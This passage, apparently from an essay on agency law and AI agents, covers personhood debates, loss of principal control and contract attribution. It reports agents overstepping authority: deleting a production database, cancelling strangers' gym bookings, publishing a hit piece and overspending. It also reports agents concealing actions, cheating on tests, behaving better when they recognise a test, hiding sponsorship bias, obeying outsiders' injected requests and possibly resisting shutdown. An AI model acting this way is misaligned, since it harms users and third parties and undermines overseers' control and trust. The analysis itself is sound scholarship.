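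An employer can satisfy both parts of this analysis by giving up the individual decisions but keeping the power to stop them. An employer that could neither override a rejection nor leave the contract would be much harder to call a principal. Lin's contrast between rote work and taking part in a decision resembles the two-chain thesis, except that, in Krafft and colleagues' view, the second chain would belong to the company behind the software.

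### Only a tool

Many lawyers would leave the law as it is and treat software as a tool used by a person or company. Their best argument is that this keeps someone answerable. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. If it had agreed, the customer could have claimed only against a chatbot that owned nothing. Desai and Riedl fear that legal personhood for software would let companies avoid liability in this way.

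The legal scholar Jack Balkin compares algorithms to the golem, a clay servant brought to life by a rabbi in Jewish legend. He writes that people who criticise an algorithm are really criticising its programming, its data and how people use it, so they are criticising the rabbi rather than the golem.

The tool view does not easily account for a user's instructions. A tool cannot exceed its authority, so if software is only a tool, it is not obvious how to distinguish a payment the user authorised from one he did not. That distinction would matter to Heyneman, whose agent committed him to the Davos sponsorship. A supporter of the tool view can still draw it, but has to base it on the rules on mistake or a statute on automated contracts instead of the law of agency.

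### Teubner's partial legal capacity

Gunther Teubner would give software partial legal capacity, which is recognition in law for limited purposes. This would mainly let a program make declarations in its principal's name, as a human representative does. In a passage that Auer quotes, Teubner also argues that if delegating decisions to algorithms offends human dignity, the law should forbid it rather than quietly permit it and then treat each case as if nobody had delegated anything.

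Auer replies that only humans have dignity, and that there is nothing to forbid on that ground because only humans make autonomous decisions in the legal sense. She mainly objects to the term "autonomy risk". She argues that autonomy in private law is a limited principle of legal design, not a risk, and that Teubner leaves nothing tangible of it when he reduces it to unpredictable decisions.

Auer also finds Teubner's argument circular, and compares it to Baron Münchhausen's claim that he pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The rules on representation assume that representatives make their own declarations and know that they are doing so. Software has no such awareness. Teubner attributes it to software by analogy with a human representative, but Auer argues that the analogy holds only if the software already has that awareness.

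A lawyer who judges declarations by outward signs may be less troubled that a program lacks awareness. Auer anticipates this and answers that a social norm would still be needed by which people treat a program's output as the program's own declaration. Whether such a norm exists is partly a question of fact, and the answer could change as more people deal with AI agents.

Auer's most damaging point is that the law can make someone pay for what software does without giving the software any legal status. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and being liable does not turn anything into a legal person. Teubner needs to show that some gap in liability remains after legislators and courts have adjusted the ordinary rules on care and proof, and Auer doubts that he can.

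### Duties without rights

A third proposal would give software duties but no powers or protections. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents should be "legal actors". The law would have to recognise that an AI agent's actions are its own and impose duties on it.

O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that the law can separate rights from duties. It already protects young children, people in comas and even corpses while expecting little or nothing of them, so it could also impose duties on an entity without protecting it. They mention, for completeness, the ugly precedent of enslaved people, who had legal duties and no rights, but they reject it as a model. They also wonder whether societies could go on withholding rights from AI agents that had become important in economic and social life.

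O'Keefe and his co-authors answer the tool view with a thought experiment. After a stabbing, we blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They consider the ability to reason about the law and act accordingly crucial, and AI systems already have it to some degree. Many legal duties also involve a state of mind such as intent. In their view, an intention may largely consist of a disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it. Software could have such a disposition without any feelings.

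Instead of giving AI agents legal duties, the law could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI. Lawyers already reason this way about the King of England, whose acts they can call lawful or unlawful although he may be immune from prosecution. O'Keefe's main objection is that AI agents may soon do things no human can, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A jury would struggle to decide whether a person who did such things had been careless. The fictive approach also could not handle a law written only for AI agents, since no human could break it.

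The proposal does not make clear how much a legal duty on the software itself would add. A fine would not deter software, and O'Keefe and his co-authors expect developers and principals to make sure that it obeys the law, which a legislature could require of them directly. The software's own duty is more useful where one party's liability depends on another's wrong, as in vicarious liability, because software without duties cannot commit a wrong.

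Legal actors would still not be agents under the current Restatement, which requires an agent to be a person. A person in its sense can hold rights as well as incur obligations, and a legal actor can only incur obligations.

### Full personhood, or only the useful parts

Full personhood would remove that obstacle. Powell argues that agency law should recognise autonomous systems as persons because personhood depends on the moral recognition of autonomy. As a second best, he describes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's workaround, in which someone sets up a limited liability company, puts software in control of it and leaves it with no human members. The company is a legal person and can be an agent. Powell acknowledges that a state could block this by amending its statute.

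A legal person can own property and be sued, but it can pay what it owes only if it has the money. A company with no members and an empty account could pay an injured customer little more than Air Canada's chatbot could have, and its creators could use it to shield themselves from liability.

Newer technology has revived the debate over whether software can be an agent in law. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, trace the debate to a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum and propose addressing the question in three stages. In the short term, courts would stretch existing law. Later, the law might create a limited personhood combined with strict liability. They leave full personhood, with what they call "posthuman" rights, for the long term.

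In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that no fact about what software really is could settle the question. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant for practical reasons and can split up. For example, software might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

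The law can treat ships and rivers as persons. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold if the owners do not appear. The law allows this because ships can do great damage and their owners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies, not because anyone thinks a ship has a mind. The ship's personhood consists mainly of its obligations to others. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for reasons related to its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people, and that status consists mainly of duties people owe to the river.

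Leibo and colleagues would apply the ship's version to an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. This is a reasonable answer to a real difficulty, but only where the software holds something worth taking. Unlike a ship, which is valuable and exists in one place, software can exist in many copies, and seizing one may leave nobody worse off. The traveller doesn't need this solution, because she knows which company sold her the booking service.

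This approach also makes the choice between the other positions less stark. Partial capacity and duties without rights become different selections from the bundle, and we can ask what each would achieve that a rule about companies would not.

### Divided loyalty and nothing to lose

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents would make poor legal agents even if the law recognized them as such. Like Auer, they point out that software has no income, reputation or freedom to lose, as human agents do. Kolt (2026) adds that the other standard remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

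The second part of the argument concerns loyalty. A human agent normally owes loyalty to one principal, and needs the informed consent of every principal to serve several. The company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the application and the user all influence what an AI agent does. Cheong and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' test of 23 language models, in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. System prompts also led models to promote predatory services such as payday loans. The models did this mainly through omission and slanted framing, which a user would find hard to detect.

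Outsiders can influence the software too, because it processes all the text it receives in the same way and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. In another study that Cheong and colleagues cite, an agent handed over 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private data after someone who was not its owner called the request urgent. The software disclosed this data without any motive, whereas a human agent who sold a client's secrets would usually have one.

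Some of this evidence will become outdated as models improve, but the division of control will not go away by itself, because it comes from how companies build and sell the software. Not all of the developer's control is disloyal to the user. Cheong and colleagues warn that software loyal only to its user would ignore its developer's safeguards and help with crimes. A human agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions, so a safeguard against fraud denies the user nothing she could have demanded of a human. A hidden preference for sponsored hotels is disloyal, because she could have demanded that a human agent choose hotels in her interest.

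A disloyal travel agent is still an agent in law, which is why her client can sue her. Divided loyalty therefore doesn't exclude software from the definition. But treating software as an agent would achieve little, because the client would acquire rights against something that cannot pay. The client would do better with a claim against whichever company steered the software.

### Agency law as a guide to design

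Desai and Riedl agree that software is not an agent in law, but they think engineers can still use agency law as a specification: a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. To keep software within its authority, they rely on technical limits, much like the spending limit that would have helped Heyneman. Programs commonly deal with each other through an API, a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another, and a payment service can refuse any request above the limit. (This helps less when an agent operates an ordinary website as a person would.)

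Loyalty has to come from training. Developers usually train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Riedl and Desai argue that this leaves out two things agency law would require, loyalty to the user and disclosure to third parties. In their example, shopping software picks the more expensive offer to suit its deployer. It may well still meet all three standards, because the user asked for a price below $500 and got one, and nobody told her anything false. Disclosure is needed so that a hotel, for example, knows whom the software is booking for and can decide whether to deal with that person, or pursue them if the bill goes unpaid.

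Cheong and colleagues notice the same change but view it less favourably. When a human agent faces something unexpected, courts assess her judgement against a general standard of care. With software, someone has to foresee the problem and program the right response.

Desai and Riedl call their proposal soft law, meaning it creates expectations that governments do not directly enforce. It could help a developer who wants to build a loyal shopping agent. But the deployer in their example earns money from the more expensive offer, and the user is unlikely to complain because they never learn of the cheaper one.

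## How do people lose control of a task they have delegated?

A principal can keep the right of control that agency law requires and still be unable to use it in time. Heyneman had the right to stop his agent before it agreed to the Davos sponsorship, but he was asleep. Principals keep human agents in line with incentives, monitoring, sanctions and the threat of dismissal. Kolt (2026) doubts in *Governing AI Agents* that any of these transfers easily to software. How much each one still helps depends on how the principal lost control.

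### Instructions that leave the means open

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt borrows this example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed it as a test for AI. The instruction does not specify which website to use, what to sell, which customers to target or how to advertise. The user could add some of these details, but she could never cover everything, and she may have left some out on purpose because she expects the agent to know the trade better than she does.

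A human agent has to fill such gaps by working out, within reason, what the principal wants, and sometimes she has to ask. The principal can also offer her a share of the profits to motivate her to pursue them, while the prospect of dismissal or a lawsuit discourages her from using fraud to do so.

A share of the profits does not motivate software. Engineers might one day build software that is motivated by money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, quoted by Kolt, points out that it would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for anyone else. Incentives are also the wrong remedy for incompetence, which Kolt thinks is often the real problem with software. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. That should help, but it would also mean more interruptions.

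Even a small request can leave much unspecified. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man called Andrew had asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent running Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular morning gym class. Minutes later, the agent told him it had found a way to book classes well before the gym normally allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, so he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* quotes the agent's reply that it had tested whether it could cancel other people's places by trying it on the first person on the list.

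Andrew had authorised a booking and, arguably, an attempt to improve his place in the queue. But he had never asked the agent to remove anyone (Android Authority, *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, 2026). The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), reports that the agent could not reverse what it had done.

Andrew could have stopped the agent when it told him about the early bookings. He knew then that it would exploit a flaw in the gym's system, but he gave it another request. The gym could have prevented the removal by checking that whoever cancelled a place was the person who held it. Andrew's wording may have contributed too. A receptionist would take "Can you move me up?" as a request for information, but an agent that can find out only by trying may treat it as permission to try.

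### Choices the principal cannot see or understand

People often hire an agent because she knows more than they do, so they can never fully check her work. Instead, they rely on progress reports, performance reviews and outside audits. The law helps by requiring the agent to tell her principal the facts he would want to know, including her own breaches of duty. If they later disagree about whether she told him enough, she has to prove that she did.

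A program can record every command it issues, which no employee does, but a principal may still understand its actions less well than an employee's, because the record does not explain why the program issued those commands. It is also unclear how a duty of disclosure would apply to software. Kolt observes that researchers have not settled what an AI agent "knows", or whether it reports this accurately when asked.

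Some agents have hidden what they did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue maintained by the evaluation organisation METR, listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions. Of these, 25 combined overreach with some form of deception, such as concealing an action. METR looks for striking cases, so we cannot infer from these numbers how common such behaviour is.

At other times the principal isn't watching the agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, turned down a small improvement proposed by a coding agent's account, crabby-rathbun. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent responded in February 2026 with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

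The agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously, had set it up to test whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had wide permissions, which included blogging, but nobody had asked it to attack anyone. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Anyone who had read the post before it went out could have stopped it. The operator could also have shut the agent down afterwards, but left it running for another six days. Software is easier to dismiss than an employee because it requires no notice period or severance pay, but the principal still has to be monitoring it and want to dismiss it.

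### Speed beyond human review

Human agents work slowly, which gives a principal some protection. An employee who misunderstands her instructions and starts clearing out the wrong storeroom will need most of the afternoon, and her manager may well notice before she finishes.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in April 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to handle reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a trial copy of the system when it came across a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, which wiped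 out the live records.

A Claude-powered agent deleted PocketOS's production database, although its task gave it no authority to touch live data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and reservations and customer sign-ups were missing just before a weekend until Railway recovered the data from copies it kept elsewhere.

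Nobody could have intervened during those nine seconds, but a human could have prevented the deletion if the agent had reported the mismatched credential and waited, or if Railway's system had asked for confirmation.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. An employee who wrote such a confession would probably lose her job and would remember the experience, but the model will be no more careful next time unless its developer retrains it. The list may also be a poor guide to what went wrong, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question.

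Kolt thinks faster monitoring can only partly solve the problem. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price find it somewhat circular to ask humans to supervise systems meant to outperform them. A principal can use other software as a monitor that keeps up with the system, but that software can fail in similar ways, and people may trust the arrangement too much. Monitoring also only detects problems, so preventing them requires something else.

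A company that relies on an agent may lose a lot of money by switching it off, and Kolt warns that some agents may become capable of resisting shutdown. Giving software a human-like concern for its own freedom, so that it had something to lose, would increase that risk.

### Small errors in long runs

An agent that rarely goes wrong at any one step can still be unreliable over a whole task. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each step has a 0.99 chance of staying within the principal's intent. The chance that a run of 100 steps stays within it from beginning to end is

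0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If an agent has a 0.999 chance of following the principal's intent at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of doing so throughout a 100-step task is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Over 1,000 steps, that chance falls to 0.37. To succeed in 99% of 100-step tasks, the agent could depart from the principal's intent only about once in 10,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that the steps are independent, and that nobody corrects departures, none of which is true of real tasks.

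Errors often cluster, for example because the agent has misread the instructions. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions for a 100-step task in one run out of ten and then goes wrong at one step in ten, but makes no errors in the other runs. Its average error rate is one step in a hundred. If errors at that rate were independent, the chance of a run without errors would be about 0.37. Here it is about 0.90, but each run in which the agent misreads the instructions contains about ten errors. A principal who knows only the average error rate cannot tell whether her agent's errors are clustered or independent.

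Correction can greatly reduce this risk, but only for steps that somebody can undo. If the agent or a reviewer catches nine departures out of ten and fully undoes them before the next step, the risk of an uncorrected departure falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per step, and the chance of completing a 100-step run without one rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

Some steps can also do more damage than others. If only five of the hundred can do lasting harm, the chance that all five stay within the principal's intent is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, even without correction. A principal with little time should therefore focus on those five.

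### Access wider than the task needs

PocketOS's agent could do lasting damage because it had far more access than its job required. It had found a token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for other requests, including deleting live data. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so the agent deleted both.

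Employers give people too much access as well. A cleaner with a master key can open every office in the building, but she knows she is there to clean, and she could lose her job or face prosecution if she read the files. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on this gap between the power an agent holds and the narrower purposes for which he may use it. Trust and the threat of sanctions keep most people from exploiting the gap, so employers can usually give out more access than a job requires without coming to harm.

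The same carelessness is more dangerous with software. The PocketOS agent could misuse the token without a motive, because it had a problem to solve and the token worked. Crane blames Cursor's agent and Railway's system. Both deserve criticism, but PocketOS could also have kept the token out of files the agent could read.

### Approval that becomes routine

A principal who insists on approving every step can lose control by a slower route. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read. The user spends 50 minutes a day on them. If one request in a thousand is bad, she meets one every five working days, after more than four hours of reading harmless ones. It would be surprising if she were still reading carefully by then. (These numbers are invented too.)

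Managers who cannot examine every expense claim they sign usually get by with spot checks, because an employee who knows that any claim may be examined has a reason to keep them all honest. Most of the benefit comes from the claims that nobody examines. A principal who delegates to software cannot count on this deterrent, so a spot check may catch only the errors in the sample.

Users who treat an agent as a partner also supervise it less, as Yao warned, and fluent output has the same effect. After the attack on Shambaugh, the technology magazine *Ars Technica* ran a story that attributed several remarks to him that he had never made. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the writers asked a chatbot for quotations from his blog, and that it invented some because the blog blocks AI tools and it could not open the page. The magazine admitted that AI had fabricated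 the quotations. Nobody had checked them against the blog, though somebody had presumably approved the article.

### How often do agents cheat?

Incidents like these show how control can fail but not how often it does. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 software environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

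Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
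| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with freely available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range is so wide that a principal's choice of model may matter as much as anything in her instructions. But small differences mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the top of that interval nearly reaches the result for the best Gemini 4 model. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

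The percentages are rates per run in scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to measure cheating, so they cannot be used in the step-by-step calculation or taken as the rate in everyday use. They also do not show bad intent. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word "cheating" in its own tests without implying that a model means to deceive anyone, but it warns that such behaviour can mislead users who have no easy way to verify success. Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

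Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took an obvious shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but if they hold up, a low rate of shortcuts in a test could partly reflect a model's ability to recognise the test.

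Instructions have some effect. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight models still passed some tasks by cheating and four cheated more than before. This complicates the claim that sanctions cannot work on software, since a threat may influence a model that has nothing to lose, perhaps because it learned from text written by people who do have something to lose. But the strictest prompt also stated the rules more clearly, so the threat may have contributed very little.

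Most complaints about agents involve fairly minor problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users. Overeagerness is the most common complaint, appearing in 43% of them. Nobody has verified the reports. An AI model rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a wasted minute, so the true share of severe cases could be lower. Even so, a principal who runs agents all day can expect to encounter a severe case eventually.

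### What limits can a principal set?

Since threats and bonuses do so little, a principal must mostly restrict what the agent can do. Narrow permissions are the most dependable restriction, because they work whether the agent has misread its instructions, lacks skill or is following a stranger's orders. If the PocketOS token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. But somebody has to decide in advance which permissions a task requires, and will sometimes get it wrong. An agent that lacks a password it needs on Friday evening may do nothing until someone supplies it on Monday.

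Confirmation takes more attention, so a principal should save it for steps that are expensive or hard to reverse. The user who faced 200 requests a day might find that only ten of them involved such steps. She could then spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes instead of 50. But if she takes half an hour to notice each request and the agent can do nothing in the meantime, ten requests delay the work by five hours. She also has to trust whoever sorted the steps, because a deletion labelled as routine will go through without her approval.

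A spending cap takes almost no attention once the principal has set it. It should apply to the total as well as to each purchase, or the agent can exceed the budget through many small payments. A cap that is too low blocks a good purchase that costs a little more. Any cap protects only against harm that costs the principal money. Andrew's agent did not spend anything when it removed a stranger from a waiting list, and neither did the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

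Revocation, or withdrawing the agent's access, is the closest equivalent to dismissal. It can limit harm that unfolds over days, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. The principal has to cancel the agent's passwords and tokens as well as close the program, because anything else that holds them can keep using them. She may also have to finish or undo a half-completed job herself.

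Logs let a principal find out what happened, repair the damage and tighten the permissions for next time, but they do not prevent the damage. Reading them takes much more effort than storing them. A run of several thousand steps produces a record that few people will open until something goes wrong, and it may contain private messages or customer data that the principal must now protect. Software can reduce the reading by flagging unusual steps, but it will miss some.

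She can also make mistakes easier to undo by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach or choosing hotel bookings that she can cancel. Backups cost money and refundable rooms are often more expensive, but neither takes much attention or slows the agent down. PocketOS recovered its data only because Railway had copies that the deletion did not affect. Shambaugh had no such remedy, because people who had read the blog post would still remember it after it was deleted.

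## Who is bound by a contract that software makes?

A contract normally requires agreement, in which one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. The Davos agent, which had no spending limit, promised the organisers 24,000 francs while Heyneman was asleep. He had never seen the acceptance they received and did not know a deal was on offer. If the organisers had also used software to sell sponsorships, the two programs could have agreed the deal before anyone on either side knew about it.

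In a simpler English case from 1971, about a car park, Lord Denning treated an automatic ticket machine as its owner's standing offer to any driver who used it. The owner did not need to know about each driver because he had fixed the terms in advance. But Heyneman had not fixed any terms. At most he had made the unusual agreement to accept, in advance, whatever his agent might accept.

A court can decide whether a contract made by software binds its user in two main ways. It can attribute everything the software does to the user, as if the user had typed each message, or it can treat the software like an agent with limited authority, whose promises bind the user only if they fall, or appear to fall, within that authority.

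### The user's own act

Most American states take the first route. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, calls contracting software an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe the software as a tool. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual or with another electronic agent, and two electronic agents can do so even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. Section 14 removes an objection to the contract but does not identify the person it binds. Section 9 does that by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments count the output of a person's electronic agent as that person's act.

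The drafters had in mind software that stays within its programming. They foresaw that electronic agents might act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

Section 10 of the Act can also release an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a customer who orders 100 chairs instead of 10 from a website with no confirmation page. This rule would not help Heyneman, whose own software made the error.

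The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) has a similar rule. Under article 12, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what the automated system did. The Convention had 18 state parties by July 2024, when UNCITRAL, the UN body that drafts model rules for international trade, adopted a newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). The General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states that December, but a model law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

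The Model Law goes further than the Convention by covering attribution in article 7. If the parties have agreed on how to decide whose act an output is, their procedure applies. Otherwise the output is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". A court can identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user need not have known about the individual steps. UNCITRAL deliberately avoided the word "decision" in its rule on legal recognition because it might suggest that software has a will of its own, whereas Beckers and Teubner's thesis depends on calling what the software does a decision.

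Article 7 may identify someone other than the company that runs the software. A travel site may operate the booking agent, but a traveller who has it book her own holiday is probably the one using it for that purpose. She can still bring a claim against the site if the system was badly designed, because the Model Law leaves her relationship with the site to other law.

This route appeals to hotels and other outsiders because they don't need to know what the traveller told her software. It is also less harsh than it first appears, since courts usually hold people to contracts they signed without reading. But those people know they are signing a contract, while the traveller may not know that her software is making one.

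### When the output is a surprise

Surprise alone does not prevent attribution under article 7. Heyneman could not escape the sponsorship merely by showing he had never expected it. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems produce, and it leaves any relief to other rules, such as the law of mistake.

Article 8 offers one such rule, which states may leave out when they enact the rest. When the law attributes an automated action to one party, the other party cannot rely on it if the first could not reasonably have expected the action and the other knew, or ought to have known, that the first did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise.

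Suppose a hotel's pricing software offers a suite at 3 francs a night instead of 300, and a guest books a fortnight. The hotel has a good case on the first condition if nothing like this had happened before, and on the second because any guest who read the price would suspect a mistake. If the software offers the suite at 240 francs instead, the guest may think she has found a discount, and the hotel has to honour the price because the rule protects it only against someone who should have suspected a mistake.

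Article 8 covers systems working as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. Its drafters disagreed about whether it was needed. Some thought existing law could deal with unexpected outputs and worried that a special rule would disturb that law, so the rule became optional.

### Software with limited authority

Beckers and Teubner prefer the second route, in which partial legal capacity would let the algorithm bind its principal. They believe courts could recognise that capacity without waiting for legislation, as courts have done for certain associations of people.

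By contrast, Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, consider it neither necessary nor desirable to treat software as a legal person to explain the contracts it makes. A court could borrow the rules on authority without deciding the software's legal status, by asking whether a human assistant with the same instructions and access would have had authority to make the deal.

Evidence of an agent's authority would often be found in the software's settings. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a command, a configuration or a permission switch could show express authority. Implied authority might arise if a user has repeatedly let the agent do a type of task without intervening. For example, a user who has allowed small purchases for months may have widened her agent's authority without noticing.

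In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner do not say what happens when software oversteps its authority. Under ordinary agency law, a contract made by a human agent who oversteps her authority does not bind the principal unless the outsider can rely on apparent authority, or the principal ratifies the contract by knowingly accepting it afterwards. If neither applies, the outsider can usually hold the agent liable. In American law, someone who claims to act for another implicitly promises that she has authority to do so, and must compensate the outsider if she does not.

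A hotel that deals with an unauthorised human agent can recover its loss from her unless she has vanished or cannot pay, but software has no money and can never compensate the hotel. The law could make the principal guarantee the software's authority, but the principal would then pay for nearly everything the software promised. Treating software as an agent would therefore have much the same result as attributing its actions to the principal.

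### Who pays for the Davos sponsorship?

Assume that the agent's messages were definite enough to make a contract, and that the governing law follows one of these approaches.

| Approach | Is Heyneman bound? | Who bears the loss? | What decides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution alone | Yes | Heyneman, who owes 24,000 francs | Whether he was using the agent to deal with the organisers |
| Attribution with article 8 | Yes, unless both conditions are met | Heyneman, or the organisers if they cannot rely on the acceptance | What he could have expected and what they should have realised |
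| Agency law | Only with actual or apparent authority, or ratification | The organisers, unless one of these applies | His instructions, what he showed the organisers and what he did when he woke |

Heyneman would find the first condition of article 8 harder to meet than it looks because, although the sponsorship was far from what he had asked for, he had let software negotiate overnight without supervision. As reports of overreaching agents accumulate, users will find it harder to claim that they could not have expected one. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, in negligence, an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of deploying it, so a deployer cannot use that unpredictability as an excuse.

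The same reports should make outsiders more suspicious, which helps Heyneman with the second condition. The Swiss businessman might have wondered whether the user had approved the price if he knew he was dealing with an AI agent, but he had little reason to ask if he thought Heyneman was writing. According to CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here’s What That Means*, the agent also followed up its first messages. The organisers may have taken this for the ordinary persistence of someone trying to get into the conference.

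Under agency law, Heyneman's instructions matter first. As Yao argues, they did not authorise a payment of this size, so the organisers would probably have to rely on apparent authority. The agent's own assurances would not count, but the organisers could point to Heyneman's conduct if he had given the agent his email account to write from. The doctrine is hard to apply, however, if they thought they were writing to Heyneman himself, because it assumes that the outsider can see there is an agent, and they would have had no belief about anyone's authority to represent him.

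Heyneman does not seem to have ratified the deal either. He said he could not pay, and the much smaller sum he eventually paid looks more like the price of a different arrangement.

Suppose the organisers had turned away another sponsor who would have paid 20,000 francs. Under plain attribution they could still claim the 24,000 from Heyneman. Under agency law, if the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority and he refused to ratify, they would be left without a sponsor and with no agent worth suing. (Whether he should compensate them for the harm, even without a contract, is a separate question.)

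The two routes differ less when article 8 applies, because article 8 and apparent authority both depend on what the outsider could reasonably believe. But if the organisers had no reason to suspect a mistake and had also received no sign from Heyneman that the agent could commit him, he would be bound under article 8 but not under agency law. The agency law result seems too generous to him, since he chose the software and could have capped its spending, while the organisers could do neither.

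### Whose knowledge counts?

Rules that depend on what a party knew are hard to apply when software made the deal and no human at that party was watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program designed by its director, Maxime Boonen. The program based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. That was roughly 250 times the market rate at the time, which was about 0.04 bitcoin.

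On 19 April 2017, Quoine, through an oversight, cut off its own trading program from outside price data. The program stopped placing orders, and soon the exchange had almost none. B2C2's program switched to its fallback price. Quoine's system then calculated that two other customers, who had traded with borrowed funds, no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, B2C2's. They paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that had been worth about 12 bitcoin.

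Quoine discovered this the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, citing a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine replied that the trades were void because the two customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 had known of the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened.

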